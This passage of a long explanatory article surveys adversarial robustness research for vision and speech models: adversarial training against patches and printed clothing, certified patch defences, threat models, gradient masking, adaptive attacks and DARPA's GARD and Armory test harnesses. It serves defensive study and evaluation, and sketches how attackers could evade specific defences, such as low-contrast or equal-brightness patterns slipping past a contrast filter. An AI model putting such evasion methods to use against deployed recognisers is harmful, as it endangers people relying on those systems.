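Three researchers are too few to establish a human limit, and people also find some clean CIFAR-10 images hard because each is only 32 pixels wide. The team's average accuracy was around 89% on the clean versions, about 25 points higher than on the attacked ones. By that estimate, the attack accounts for only part of the gap between human accuracy on the attacked images and 100%, and the difficulty of the images accounts for the rest. Still, the study gives good reason to doubt that a bound of eight levels always preserves the true label.

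Later results are consistent with the forecast. The MeanSparse model, which has the same depth and width as Bartoldson and colleagues' best network, raised the CIFAR-10 record by only 1.6 points. UCSC-VLAA's large gain came on ImageNet, where earlier adversarial training had used much less data, so it doesn't show that CIFAR-10 has a higher limit.

### Whether scale alone helps

All of those models had adversarial training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel et al., 2025) examined whether ordinary models become more robust as they grow. It tested 36 vision models, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images, against random changes, geometric masks, pasted objects, image corruptions and artistic renderings. The attacks were black-box, so they did not use the model's gradient, and they had no size limit on their changes.

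The attack success rate fell by 3.2 percentage points on average with ten times as much training data, and by 13.4 points with ten times as many parameters. These effects overlap because larger models also tended to have more data (correlation 0.59). Over the whole range of dataset sizes, the trend predicts a fall from about 36% to 23%.

Individual models departed widely from that trend. Attacks succeeded least often against DINOv2-G, at 10.3%, which was trained on carefully selected images. The SigLIP models did slightly worse despite having about 155 times as much data. Several CLIP models, trained on images and captions from the web, did worse than their amount of data would suggest. Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that data quality, architecture and training objective matter more than scale alone.

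The study provides no evidence that scale protects against PGD. A model that recognises a fox behind a coloured mask 90% of the time may still fail completely when an attacker uses its gradient to choose pixel changes, as the ordinary network on RobustBench did.

### Outside the bound

Zimmerli and colleagues also trained three networks on images with geometric masks. The networks learned to handle new mask shapes but not new mask colours. By comparison, six people shown images with one of the mask patterns averaged over 93% accuracy at every opacity tested.

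Training against small pixel changes can be just as specific to the changes it uses. Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer of their handwritten-digit network used only three of its 32 filters. Those three ignored pixel values below a threshold, so a small change to a black pixel never reached the rest of the network. The researchers had trained the network against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel (ε = 0.3) on a scale from 0 to 1, and its accuracy dropped sharply just beyond that limit.

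Robustness to one kind of pixel change sometimes carries over to others. UCSC-VLAA's ViT-g scored 71.0% under the l-infinity bound used in training and 70.4% under an l2 bound, but only 46.7% under an l1 bound, which limits the sum of all the changes. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* found that a small change to the architecture, redesigning the first layers, improved robustness to l1 and l2 attacks more than to the l-infinity attacks used in training.

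The l1 result is the most relevant to stickers, because an l1 attacker can make large changes to a few pixels. But the usual ImageNet limit is a total change of 75, with each color channel scaled from 0 to 1, which is only enough to turn 25 pixels from black to white. A sticker that covers 5% of a 224 by 224 image changes about 2,500 pixels.

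## Adversarial training against patches, clothing and played-back sound

Wu and colleagues measured how well adversarial training against small pixel changes protects networks from physical attacks. They attacked the trained networks with simulated versions of the printed glasses from Sharif and colleagues and the stop-sign stickers from Eykholt and colleagues.

Before adversarial training, a face recogniser for ten people identified 98.94% of test images correctly. Some versions were then trained against PGD with ε = 4 or ε = 8, and others in stages, with ε doubling from 4 to 32. The attacker could change only the pixels covered by spectacle frames. Even the most robust version, trained with ε = 8, identified fewer than 40% of faces under strong attacks and fewer than 70% of unaltered faces. Against attacks on stop signs, the best adversarially trained network stayed below 50% accuracy,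 and most of the others did little better than the original network.

Wu and colleagues also attacked the face recognisers with small pixel changes, to check whether adversarial training had failed on these networks altogether. Under twenty steps of PGD with ε = 8, the network trained in stages up to ε = 16 was right on 73.62% of images, while the original network was right on none. The training had therefore worked against the kind of pixel changes it covered, but it had not covered glasses.

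### Training on the worst rectangle

Glasses and stickers have little in common except that they cover part of the object. Wu and colleagues therefore defined a permitted set in which the attacker places one rectangle of fixed size anywhere in the image and fills it with almost any pattern. Each training image goes through four steps:

1. The program slides a plain grey rectangle over the image and computes the loss at every position.
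2. It keeps the position with the highest loss.
3. It runs 30 or 50 steps of PGD on the pixels inside the rectangle, each of which may change by up to half the brightness range.
4. It updates the network on the resulting image with the correct label, as in ordinary adversarial training.

Choosing the position with a grey rectangle saves computation. A rectangle of 100 by 50 pixels fits into a face image of 224 by 224 pixels in 21,875 positions, and running 30 steps of PGD at each would take more than 650,000 steps per image. Testing each position with a grey rectangle instead takes 21,875 forward passes, plus 30 steps of PGD at the chosen position. A faster version uses the gradient to pick 30 promising positions and tests only those. Both versions can miss the worst case, because the best position for a grey rectangle may not be the best one for an optimised pattern.

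For traffic signs, the rectangle was a square of 7 by 7 pixels, about 5% of the image. The network trained this way classified over 90% of stop signs correctly under strong sticker attacks, or about 85% when training used the faster search. It recognised every unaltered stop sign, and its accuracy on all 16 kinds of sign was about 95%, compared with 98.69% for the original network. The face recogniser also became much more robust to attacks using glasses. It withstood patches that covered 20% of the image, twice the area of the rectangles used in training.

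The test set held only 40 stop signs, so a model that gets 37 right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 80% to 97%. Pixel-bound training stayed below 50%, so the improvement is real, but its exact size is uncertain. All the attacks were digital, and the models did not have to find the sign in a street scene first.

### Patches and faint noise for detectors

Searching for the worst rectangle takes a lot of computation for an object detector, because one image may hold many objects and each needs its own search. If each person requires 30 passes through the network for the search and another 30 for PGD, an image with five people needs 300 passes for one update. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs only one pass per update.

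1. The program gives each box a 50% chance of receiving a square patch, centred at a random point near the middle of the box. If the patch always sat in the same place, the detector could learn to work out the box from the patch. The side of the square is 0.28 times the box's diagonal, here 28 pixels, so the patch covers about a sixth of the box.
2. It divides the square into 64 cells and computes the average size of the loss gradient in each. It keeps the 32 cells with the largest gradients, where a change affects the loss most, and discards the rest.
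3. It changes the pixels in those cells by up to 64 brightness levels, and adds a faint perturbation of up to four levels to every pixel in the image.
4. It updates the perturbations and the detector's parameters from the same backward pass, as in free adversarial training, and uses each batch eight times.

The third step adds faint noise that no physical attacker could apply. Li and colleagues included it because adversarial clothing covers far more of a person than a patch does, and training on larger patches didn't work. The table gives average precision (in %) for detectors trained with three sizes of square, each divided into 16 cells. AdvPatch is the cardboard patch of Thys and colleagues, AdvTexture is the repeating pattern that covers a whole garment, and AdvCaT is the camouflage of Hu and colleagues.

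| Side, as a share of the diagonal | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 78.3 | 50.8 | 46.2 |
| 0.42 | 80.4 | 49.1 | 38.5 |
| 0.57 | 63.4 | 24.6 | 43.6 |

Training with the largest square, which covers two thirds of the example box, halved the detector's precision against AdvTexture and also made it less resistant to the small cardboard patch. Li and colleagues guess that such large patches hide so much of the object that the detector has too little left to learn from. Faint noise, by contrast, can cover the whole body and leave the person visible.

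They tested the finished method on Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, with attack patterns optimised against each defended version. For the clothing attacks, they rendered a 3D figure in the patterned clothes against photographs of real scenes.

| Training | Clean photographs | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Small pixel changes only | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
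| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Ten defences that don't use adversarial training scored no more than 6% against either kind of clothing. Most of them filter the image or the detector's internal features.

The faint noise was essential. When trained with square patches alone, the detector scored 35.4% against AdvPatch, slightly worse than with ordinary training, and below 2% against the clothing. Adding the noise raised the scores to 72.8% for AdvPatch, 24.9% for AdvTexture and 19.5% for AdvCaT. Choosing cells by their gradients accounted for the rest of the improvement.

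The results depend heavily on the settings, however. Precision against AdvTexture was 43.7% when the program kept 30% of the cells instead of half, and 19.0% when it kept 70%. If Li and colleagues chose the settings based on results against these same three attacks, the method would probably do somewhat worse against a new one. Two of their tables also give 63.3% instead of 60.2% for what appears to be the same detector.

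For a physical test, Li and colleagues ran both detectors on four videos of people wearing the printed clothes indoors and outdoors. The makers of AdvTexture and AdvCaT supplied the videos. The ordinary detector often missed the wearers and the PBCAT detector found them in most frames, but the paper gives no detection rates. The clothes are older than PBCAT, so nobody could have designed them to defeat it.

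### A filter for strong patterns

Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, combined adversarial training with a filter. They noticed that adversarial patches and clothes contain stronger contrasts than ordinary parts of a photograph at almost every scale, from fine grain to broad blotches. The filter blurs these contrasts before the image reaches the detector.

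It converts the image to greyscale and divides it into blocks of two by two pixels. If the top row of a block holds the brightness values a and b, and the bottom row c and d, the filter computes three differences:

(b + d − a − c)/2, (c + d − a − b)/2 and (a + d − b − c)/2

They measure contrast from left to right, from top to bottom and along the diagonals. The strength of the block is the square root of the sum of their squares. A plain grey block has a strength of 0. A block with 0.2 in its left column and 0.8 in its right column has a strength of 0.6, well above the threshold of 0.17. The filter averages the strengths of neighbouring blocks and blurs the areas that exceed the threshold. It then repeats the process on coarser versions of the image to find larger patterns. (The mathematical name for this is a discrete wavelet transform.)

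An attacker who knows the threshold can keep the contrast below it. Zhang and colleagues restricted a patch to brightness values between 0.415 and 0.585, which cut the average precision of an ordinary detector with the filter to 58.78%. They therefore put the filter in front of a detector trained against small pixel changes, so that the filter would handle strong patterns and the training would handle faint ones. This combination kept an average precision of 88.00% against the strongest of three attacks adapted to the filter.

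Their theoretical argument for this combination has a gap. They prove that small pixel changes produce only weak contrasts, and conclude that an attacker who avoids strong contrasts can make only small pixel changes. This does not follow, because repainting a black wall white changes every pixel greatly but creates no contrast within the wall. The filter works in greyscale, so it would also miss a pattern whose colours differ in hue but not in brightness. An attacker might get past both defences with gradual changes of shade, or with colours of equal brightness. The combination did worst against AdvCaT, whose few camouflage colours limit the contrast.

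Zhang and colleagues also tested defences on video frames of people wearing AdvTexture and AdvCaT clothes, using 192 frames from six videos for each attack. The table compares average precision on these frames with average precision in simulation, where the attacker adapted the pattern to each defence. LGS and Jedi are earlier defences that look for suspicious regions and suppress them.

| Defence | AdvTexture, adapted | AdvTexture, filmed | AdvCaT, adapted | AdvCaT, filmed |
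|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 5.94 |
| LGS | 3.91 | 0.44 | 4.25 | 98.83 |
| Jedi | 2.30 | 80.36 | 0.70 | 92.85 |
| Adversarial training | 29.08 | 99.01 | 39.59 | 100 |
| Filter and adversarial training | 70.08 | 100 | 54.64 | 100 |

The defence scored 100% on the filmed clothes, which were optimised against an undefended detector. Zhang and colleagues say clearly that the videos test only this non-adaptive case, in which the attacker knows nothing about the defence. Success in such a test doesn't show that a defence will withstand an attacker who knows about it. Jedi scored 92.85% on the filmed camouflage but 0.70% once the attacker took it into account. The 100% is good evidence that the defence stops these particular clothes. For clothes designed against the defence, the better estimates are 70% and 55%, both from simulation.

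Adversarial training alone scored 99% and 100% on the videos, so they also can't show what the filter contributes. The filter's benefit appears only in the adapted tests, and the filter makes detection about two and a half times slower.

Nobody seems to have printed clothes designed to defeat either PBCAT or the filter. That test seems needed because one real outfit defeated several earlier defences, according to the title of *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*. It would help if other researchers ran it, since Xiaolin Hu of Tsinghua University co-authored the work on both defences and both clothing attacks.

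### Guarantees

A defence that survives every attack tried against it may still fail against a stronger one. A certified defence comes with a proof of how well it must perform. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) defines a patch certificate as a lower bound on the model's performance when the attacker can choose any allowed region of the image and put anything in it. The bound holds even if the attacker knows the defence, because it covers every pattern.

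Randomised smoothing is the best-known certified method for small changes. The defender adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies them all and returns the most common label. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of σ and the top label comes up with probability p, which is more than one half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the answer cannot change as long as the l2 norm of the perturbation is less than:

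σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard normal curve with a share p of the area to its left. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. A sticker that covers 2% of a 224 by 224 colour image changes about 3,000 colour values. If each changes by 0.5, the norm of the change is about 27, more than twenty times the certified radius.

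The guarantee therefore doesn't cover stickers, and smoothing didn't work well against them in practice either. Wu and colleagues found that a face recogniser with smoothing was less than 20% accurate against adversarial glasses. On stop signs, smoothing gave slightly above 60% accuracy, which was better than pixel-bound training, but it required 1,000 noisy copies of each image.

*PatchCleanser* (2021) introduced a certificate for patches that works with any image classifier. The defender prepares a set of masks, large enough and placed closely enough that at least one completely covers a patch of the permitted size, wherever it is. The classifier then labels the image under each mask. If all the labels agree, the defender accepts that label. If they don't, the defender takes each masked image with a minority label and adds a second mask, trying every mask in the set one at a time. If a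 minority label stays the same under every second mask, the defender accepts it. If none does, the defender uses the majority label.

Suppose the classifier is right on the clean image under every possible pair of masks. The proof that no patch can then cause an error has three steps:

1. One of the first masks hides the patch completely. What remains is part of the clean image, so the classifier labels it correctly. If all the labels agree, they must agree on the correct one.
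2. A masked image with a wrong label can't keep it in the second round, because one of the second masks also hides the patch and brings back the correct label. The defender therefore never accepts a wrong minority label.
3. The image from step 1 keeps its correct label under every second mask. If the correct label is in the minority, the defender accepts it. If it is in the majority, it wins because every minority label fails.

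Checking all the pairs requires the correct label, so a defender can count the certified images in a labeled test set but can't certify a new image from a camera.

According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), this method classified 83.9% of clean ImageNet images correctly and certified 62.1% against a square patch covering 2% of the image. It did much worse on traffic signs. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026), the original method certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of images for two networks, against a patch covering 2.4% of the image. The networks had never seen masked signs and often misclassified them. Training them on masked images raised the certified shares to 53.5% and 60.0% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points.

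When the researchers applied real adversarial patches digitally, the better of the two networks classified 85.7% of images correctly. They designed the patches against the undefended network, so a patch designed against the defended network might lower accuracy further. The network's accuracy against the worst possible patch must therefore be between 60.0% and 85.7%.

Certification took 666 passes through the network per image, one for each of 36 single masks and 630 pairs of masks. This required so much computation that the researchers tested only 2,000 of their 12,630 images. The certificates also apply only to small patches. Sharif and colleagues' glasses cover about three times as much of the image, and clothing covers most of a person. A certificate for one square doesn't extend to several separate stickers, such as those Eykholt and colleagues put on their stop sign.

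### Played-back sound

There is little evidence on adversarial training against played-back sound. The 2022 survey *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications* describes it only as a promising approach borrowed from computer vision. No prominent study since seems to have trained a speech or speaker recogniser adversarially and then attacked it through a loudspeaker.

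In principle, a defender could include the room in the minimax objective:

minimise 𝔼[ max over δ in S of L(f((x + δ) * h + n), y) ] over θ

As before, h is a room impulse response and n is background noise. This imaginary attacker is at least as strong as a real one, who must choose δ without knowing the room. But the defender still has to choose S. Limiting how much each sample may change would repeat the mistake Wu and colleagues found in images, because attacks such as that of Liao and colleagues can change every sample by a large amount and still leave the words clear to a listener.

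Most work on defending against over-the-air attacks concerns detection instead. Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025) studied speaker verification in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*. A speaker verification system, such as one used for telephone banking, compares a voice with a stored sample and accepts it if the two are similar enough. They assembled about 800 hours of adversarial audio, most of which they played through one of three loudspeakers and recorded on one of three phones. They did all the playback in a soundproof studio, with the phone 0.3 metres from the loudspeaker.

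After playback, attacks computed on one verification network, ECAPA, still fooled that network every time. On another network, RawNet, the success rate was 33.5%, but it rose to 66.9% when the researchers optimised the attack through a neural network that imitates playback and recording. These rates are much higher than most of those for attacks that have to produce an exact transcript, probably because the attacker only has to push one similarity score over a threshold. The quiet studio and the short distance must also have helped.

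The detector learns only from genuine speech, so it is not fitted to known attacks. It maps each recording to a point in a feature space, fits a small sphere around the genuine ones, and treats anything outside it as an attack. Its equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the rates of missed attacks and false alarms are equal, was 11.2%.

The detector wrongly flagged 2.6% of genuine clips from audiobooks but 19.9% of those from YouTube videos, which contain more background noise. If a bank received ten attacks and 10,000 genuine calls as noisy as the YouTube clips, the detector would catch about nine of the attacks but also flag nearly 2,000 of the genuine calls. These tests, like those of the filmed clothes, were non-adaptive, meaning that the attackers did not know about the detector.

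Detection is more useful here than it would be for a car, because a bank can reject a suspicious call and ask for other proof of identity. Wu and colleagues point out that even perfect detection doesn't settle what to do with an adversarial input. A car that detects a tampered sign must still either stop or drive on.

### Attacks outside the trained set

Adversarial training sometimes protects against attacks that were not part of the training. Training on rectangles protected against adversarial glasses, and PBCAT protected against adversarial clothing although its training images contained none. But this effect is hard to predict. Li and colleagues also tested two other detectors, FCOS and DN-DETR, and the table shows average precision against AdvTexture.

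| Detector | Ordinary training | Small pixel changes only | PBCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.2 | 30.5 | 60.2 |
| FCOS | 0.0 | 30.1 | 55.1 |
| DN-DETR | 0.3 | 0.0 | 16.8 |

Training against small pixel changes helped two of the detectors but not the third, FCOS, where it lowered precision against the cardboard patch from 53.9% to 29.9%. A method that works on one detector may therefore fail on another, even against the same attack.

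A recogniser may have to handle new objects as well as new attacks. A face recogniser at a door, for example, should label strangers as unknown instead of picking the closest match. Shao, Perera and colleagues (2022), in *Open-set Adversarial Defense with Clean-Adversarial Mutual Learning*, trained a network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and measured how well it separated these from the other four. On a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect, it scored 83.72% on clean images and 45.98% under attack. They argue that existing defences don't solve this problem because they learn only from known classes. Their own method, which also trains the network to reconstruct the clean image, raised the score under attack to 73.72%.

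Training on a wider range of attacks can make a detector less robust. When PBCAT's training allowed larger patches, the detector became less robust even to small ones. Attackers also keep finding new patterns. *AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) builds camouflage from small tiles, optimises both the tiles and their arrangement, and reports that the printed clothes work at various distances and angles. PBCAT's published results predate these clothes, and its training does not guarantee that the detector would recognise someone wearing them.

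## Credible adversaries and the design of test harnesses

The filmed clothes were finished before anyone built the defences they were tested against. Whether that made the tests too easy depends on whom the defences are meant to stop. A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows, can access and can change. An adversary is credible if a single person or group could plausibly fit the whole description and would not have a much easier way to get what they want.

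Six properties describe such an adversary: goal, knowledge, access, budget, number of attempts and willingness to be noticed. The table lists them for two invented attackers.

| | Banned visitor at a stadium gate | Fraudster calling a telephone bank |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Match nobody on a watchlist | Pass as one particular customer |
| Knowledge | Knows that cameras check faces | Has recordings of the customer's voice |
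| Access | Own face and clothes | The phone line |
| Budget | A few hundred dollars | A computer and several weeks |
| Attempts | One per match | Three before the bank locks the account |
| Willingness to be noticed | Low, because guards are watching | High, if no person is listening |

The number of attempts can matter as much as the success rate. If an attack works 5% of the time and the attempts are independent, the fraudster has a 14% chance of at least one success in three calls and a 40% chance in ten. The visitor has one attempt, but a group of ten banned visitors has ten attempts if it only needs to get one member inside.

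### Are research attackers realistic?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that most research on defences has no credible adversary. They found more than fifty papers with much the same rules, in which the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may change it only slightly. They looked for a real product whose attackers would need the change to be undetectable, and found none. For example, someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture, because the viewers don't mind. A spammer makes an image from scratch, so there is no original to stay close to.

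They made a similar objection to adversarial stop signs. An attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag over it. Either method requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Designers of self-driving cars have to plan for missing signs anyway, since wind also blows them down.

Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and waits for the model to make an ordinary mistake. Adversarial training often raises the error rate on unaltered images, which makes this attack more likely to succeed.

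Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed on this point. He argued that security depends less on how often errors occur than on whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them on other models. He also thought that assuming an attacker is always present is as unrealistic as assuming one never is. The paper reproduces a comparison in which one robust model beat an undefended model only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

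Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022) that real attackers get past machine-learning systems with simple tactics, and that security staff have therefore given adversarial defences low priority. They want threat models based on what an attack would cost. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) similarly suggests that white-box attacks are rarely seen because they are so hard to carry out against a real system. This evidence is about past attackers, however, and attackers may have more reason to try complicated tactics if defenders block the simple ones.

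Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, argue that a defence must be tested against an attacker who knows exactly how it works, a rule taken from cryptography and known there as Kerckhoffs' principle. A defender may keep a small secret, such as a key or fresh random numbers, if it is easy to replace and queries to the system don't reveal it. The method doesn't qualify, because it may leak and the defender can't quickly change it. The paper sees no justification for studying attackers unaware of the defence, since stopping them is almost no evidence that the defence would stop anyone else.

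Gilmer and colleagues mainly object to tests that give the attacker unrealistic goals and limits, while Carlini and colleagues mainly object to tests that assume the attacker knows unrealistically little about the defence. These objections conflict less than they seem to, because a test can meet both by allowing only stickers that somebody could make and assuming that their designer has read the defence's code.

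Researchers disagree about how valuable it is to study small pixel changes. Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers aren't limited to them, but think that a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks. Gilmer and colleagues see no clear link to security. Results on physical attacks partly support each side. Training against small pixel changes alone gave Wu and colleagues' networks little protection against glasses, but PBCAT's protection against clothing depended on including such changes in training.

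### Gradient masking

Some defences remove or distort the slope that PGD follows without removing the model's errors, which is called gradient masking. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classification. Values of 118 and 119 both become 112, so a slight change doesn't affect the output and the slope is zero. PGD therefore never moves, and the model looks robust. But with ε = 8, an attacker may raise the pixel from 118 to 126, which rounds to 128. The rounding turns a change of 8 levels into a change of 16, so the defence may even have made the model easier to fool.

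An attacker who knows about the rounding can compute the gradient as if it had not happened, using the straight-through estimator already described for printing. Carlini and colleagues mention two other remedies: estimating the gradient from queries and choosing a different loss.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Its attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partially. The attacks stayed within the limits specified for each defence, such as a bound of about eight brightness levels per pixel, and took between 100 and 10,000 gradient steps. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 defences that this paper and two others showed to be weaker than originally reported.

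A defence that appears more robust against a stronger attacker, which Gilmer and colleagues call hardness inversion, is a warning sign that the stronger attack was poorly run. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can by ignoring the extra information. If a paper reports 60% accuracy under white-box attack and 40% under black-box attack, the white-box attack must have missed errors that the black-box attack found.

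### Adaptive attacks

Gradient masking is only one way an evaluation can go wrong. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) broke all thirteen defences it examined, most of which had been published with some attempt at an adaptive evaluation. For each one, the researchers first read the paper and its source code for reasons why it might fail. They then wrote a loss function with usable gradients, chose a way to minimise it, and revised both after seeing what went wrong. They accept that some versions of the ideas behind these defences may still improve robustness.

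A dispute over a defence called Sabre shows that researchers still don't agree on what counts as an adaptive evaluation. According to *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), Sabre's developers ran a set of fixed attacks, reported the lowest accuracy and called this adaptive. They also considered attacks that don't use gradients out of scope. The paper objects that anyone who can compute a gradient can also ignore it, and that hundreds of defences already resist some fixed set of attacks.

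The critics have the better argument, but their standard is hard to automate because designing an attack for a new defence still takes a person who has studied it. A fixed set of attacks such as AutoAttack lets researchers compare many models on equal terms.

### GARD and its scores

DARPA, the US military's research agency, set up a programme to develop general defences and better ways to test them. Its call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), planned four years of work on images, sound and video. No organisation could both build defences and run the test bed. Attackers would range from those who knew everything about the model to those who could not even query it. Each of the three phases would include at least one physical test, and the other tests would be digital or simulated.

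GARD's main score uses three accuracies: N with no attack and no defence, P under attack with no defence, and M under attack with the new defence. The score is the share of lost accuracy that the defence recovers:

(M − P) / (N − P)

If an attack lowers accuracy from 90% to 10% and the defence raises it to 50%, the score is 0.5. A further score compares the new defence with an existing one, whose accuracy under attack is B:

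(M − P) / (B − P)

If the existing defence reaches 30%, the comparison score is 2. For sound and video, the targets for the final phase were above 0.95 on the main score and above 100 on the comparison score. A defended system under attack is rarely more accurate than an undefended system that is not under attack, so the comparison score can realistically exceed 100 only if the existing defence recovers less than 1% of the lost accuracy, however strong the new defence is.

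DARPA also ruled that the programme would rely on published attacks and that teams should not develop new ones, though the test-bed team could adapt these to each scenario. By Carlini and colleagues' standard, this restriction is a weakness, because attacks tuned against old defences may fail on a new one for reasons unrelated to robustness.

### What an Armory scenario fixes

GARD's test bed is Armory, a software framework written mainly by Two Six Technologies. It takes most of its attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), an open library of attacks and defences that began outside GARD. A test harness like this runs the same model on clean inputs, on attacked inputs and with a defence in place, and records the results. Because attacks and defences have standard interfaces, a researcher can replace one without changing anything else.

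Armory's *Scenarios* lists what each test holds fixed. The table summarises three of them.

| | Driving images | Speech | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Find objects in a simulated city | Transcribe speech | Name the action in a clip |
| Data | Scenes from CARLA, a driving simulator | LibriSpeech, a speech dataset | UCF101, 13,320 clips of 101 actions |
| Attacker's goal | Degrade detection | A wrong, chosen or contradictory transcript | Any wrong label |
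| Permitted change | A patch of set size and shape | Noise at a set level | A limited digital change |
| Example attacks | Robust DPatch, Adversarial Patch | PGD, Imperceptible ASR | PGD, flicker, altered frame border |
| Simple defence | JPEG compression | MP3 compression | Video compression |
| Main measures | Average precision, missed and false objects | Word error rate, noise level | Accuracy, size of change |

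The driving scenes contain a green-screen rectangle where the attacker's patch will go. The software uses lighting data to draw the patch roughly as a printed one would look. In a related video scenario, the patch must keep the same texture in every frame while the camera moves, just as a real printed pattern would.

The speech scenario shows why the measure of an attack's success has to depend on the attacker's goal. Changing "he is a good person" to "he is a bad person" gives a word error rate of only 20%, but reverses the meaning. Armory therefore also uses an entailment test, in which a language model classifies whether the transcript contradicts what the speaker said. In Armory's *Audio ASR Baseline Evaluation*, 5% of the transcripts of 100 unaltered recordings contradicted the speaker. Under a targeted attack, this rose to 98% when the speech had 100 times the power of the added noise,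 and 53% when it had 10,000 times the power. The attacks altered audio files directly, and the results were not played through a loudspeaker.

### Reading a baseline table

Armory's published object detection results include the following tests on 20 development images. Precision here means mean average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Attack | Defence | Precision, clean | Precision, attacked | False objects per image, clean | False objects per image, attacked |
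|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust DPatch | None | 0.78 | 0.69 | 6.2 | 7.85 |
| Robust DPatch | JPEG | 0.62 | 0.50 | 3.0 | 9.4 |
| Adversarial Patch | None | 0.78 | 0.01 | 6.2 | 91.5 |

The clean columns are the control. The detector already reported about six false objects per image without an attack, so Robust DPatch added fewer than two more. The clean images probably show the green rectangle, and if so, they also control for the effect of a plain object of that size in the scene.

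The two undefended rows use the same images and detector. Someone who ran only Robust DPatch would conclude that a patch lowers the detector's precision by 0.09. Adversarial Patch reduces it to almost zero. The detector was equally vulnerable in both tests, but Robust DPatch was too weak to reveal it.

JPEG compression lowered the detector's precision more than the Robust DPatch attack did. Precision was 0.62 with compression and no attack, compared with 0.69 for the undefended detector under attack. On GARD's main score, with precision in place of accuracy, the defence scores (0.50 − 0.69) / (0.78 − 0.69), or about −2.1.

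The table has no result for its strongest attack, Adversarial Patch, against the JPEG compression defence. Armory explains that its compression code was not fully differentiable, so the attack could not compute a gradient through it. An adaptive attacker would approximate the gradient, as in the rounding example.

Twenty images is also a small sample. On two other sets of 25 images, Robust DPatch with the same settings lowered the undefended detector's precision by 0.42 and 0.11, compared with 0.09 here. Chance may not explain the whole difference, because the sets were designed to test different kinds of error, but the result on one set does not reliably predict the result on another.

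Armory's speech results are also easy to misread, because word error rate seems to have opposite meanings in different rows. For targeted PGD, it compares the transcript with what the speaker really said, so a rate of 1.03 means that the transcript was wrong, but not necessarily that the attacker got the chosen phrase. For the Imperceptible ASR attack, the rate falls from 0.63 to 0.11 as the attack takes more steps. That makes sense only if the rate compares the transcript with the attacker's phrase, so that a low rate means the attack succeeded.

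### Photographs of printed patches

The APRICOT dataset, which DARPA (2021) released with Armory, contains over 1,000 photographs of real scenes with printed adversarial patches in them. Each patch was designed to make a detector report one of ten kinds of object. The photographs include real printing errors, lighting and camera noise, and researchers can test new detectors on the same images without printing any patches.

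But the patches in the photographs are fixed. Their makers optimised them against particular detectors, so they are transfer attacks against any other detector and non-adaptive attacks against any later defence. If a new defence blurs strong patterns, nobody can make the photographed patches fainter to evade it. This is why Jedi could do well on the filmed camouflage and still fail against camouflage adapted to it.

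A failure on APRICOT is still informative, because it shows that a printed pattern not designed for the detector fools it. Good performance on APRICOT is much weaker evidence that the detector is robust.

A later dataset, Dynamic APRICOT, avoids this problem by photographing green boards instead of finished patches. It covers 15 scenes from several distances, heights and angles. The attacker can optimise a new patch against the defended detector, and software then draws it onto the board using the recorded lighting. But the patch is never printed, so the drawn version may leave out some of the changes a printer and camera would make.

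GARD also released a set of deliberately broken defences, called "test dummies", so that researchers can practise finding the flaws. The dummies are a sensible complement to a harness, because a fixed list of attacks can't supply the skill that adaptive attacks require.

### What is still maintained

GARD has ended. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that it was due to wind down in the 2024 fiscal year and had passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. Two Six Technologies archived the original Armory in 2024. Ecosyste.ms' *armory-library* describes its successor as a smaller Python library that concentrates on evasion attacks. The latest code change Ecosyste.ms records for the library is from July 2025, so researchers should check whether anyone still maintains it before relying on it.

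ART was updated more recently. Version 1.20.1 came out in July 2025, according to pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*, and OpenTrain lists a code change in December 2025. The Chief Digital and AI Office has funded HEART, an extension of ART for testing and evaluation.

Test software can be a security risk. Debian's *CVE-2026-31229* describes a flaw in one component of ART, up to version 1.20.1, that lets a malicious model file run code on the tester's computer. Anyone evaluating a model from an untrusted source should isolate the test.

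### What success and failure prove

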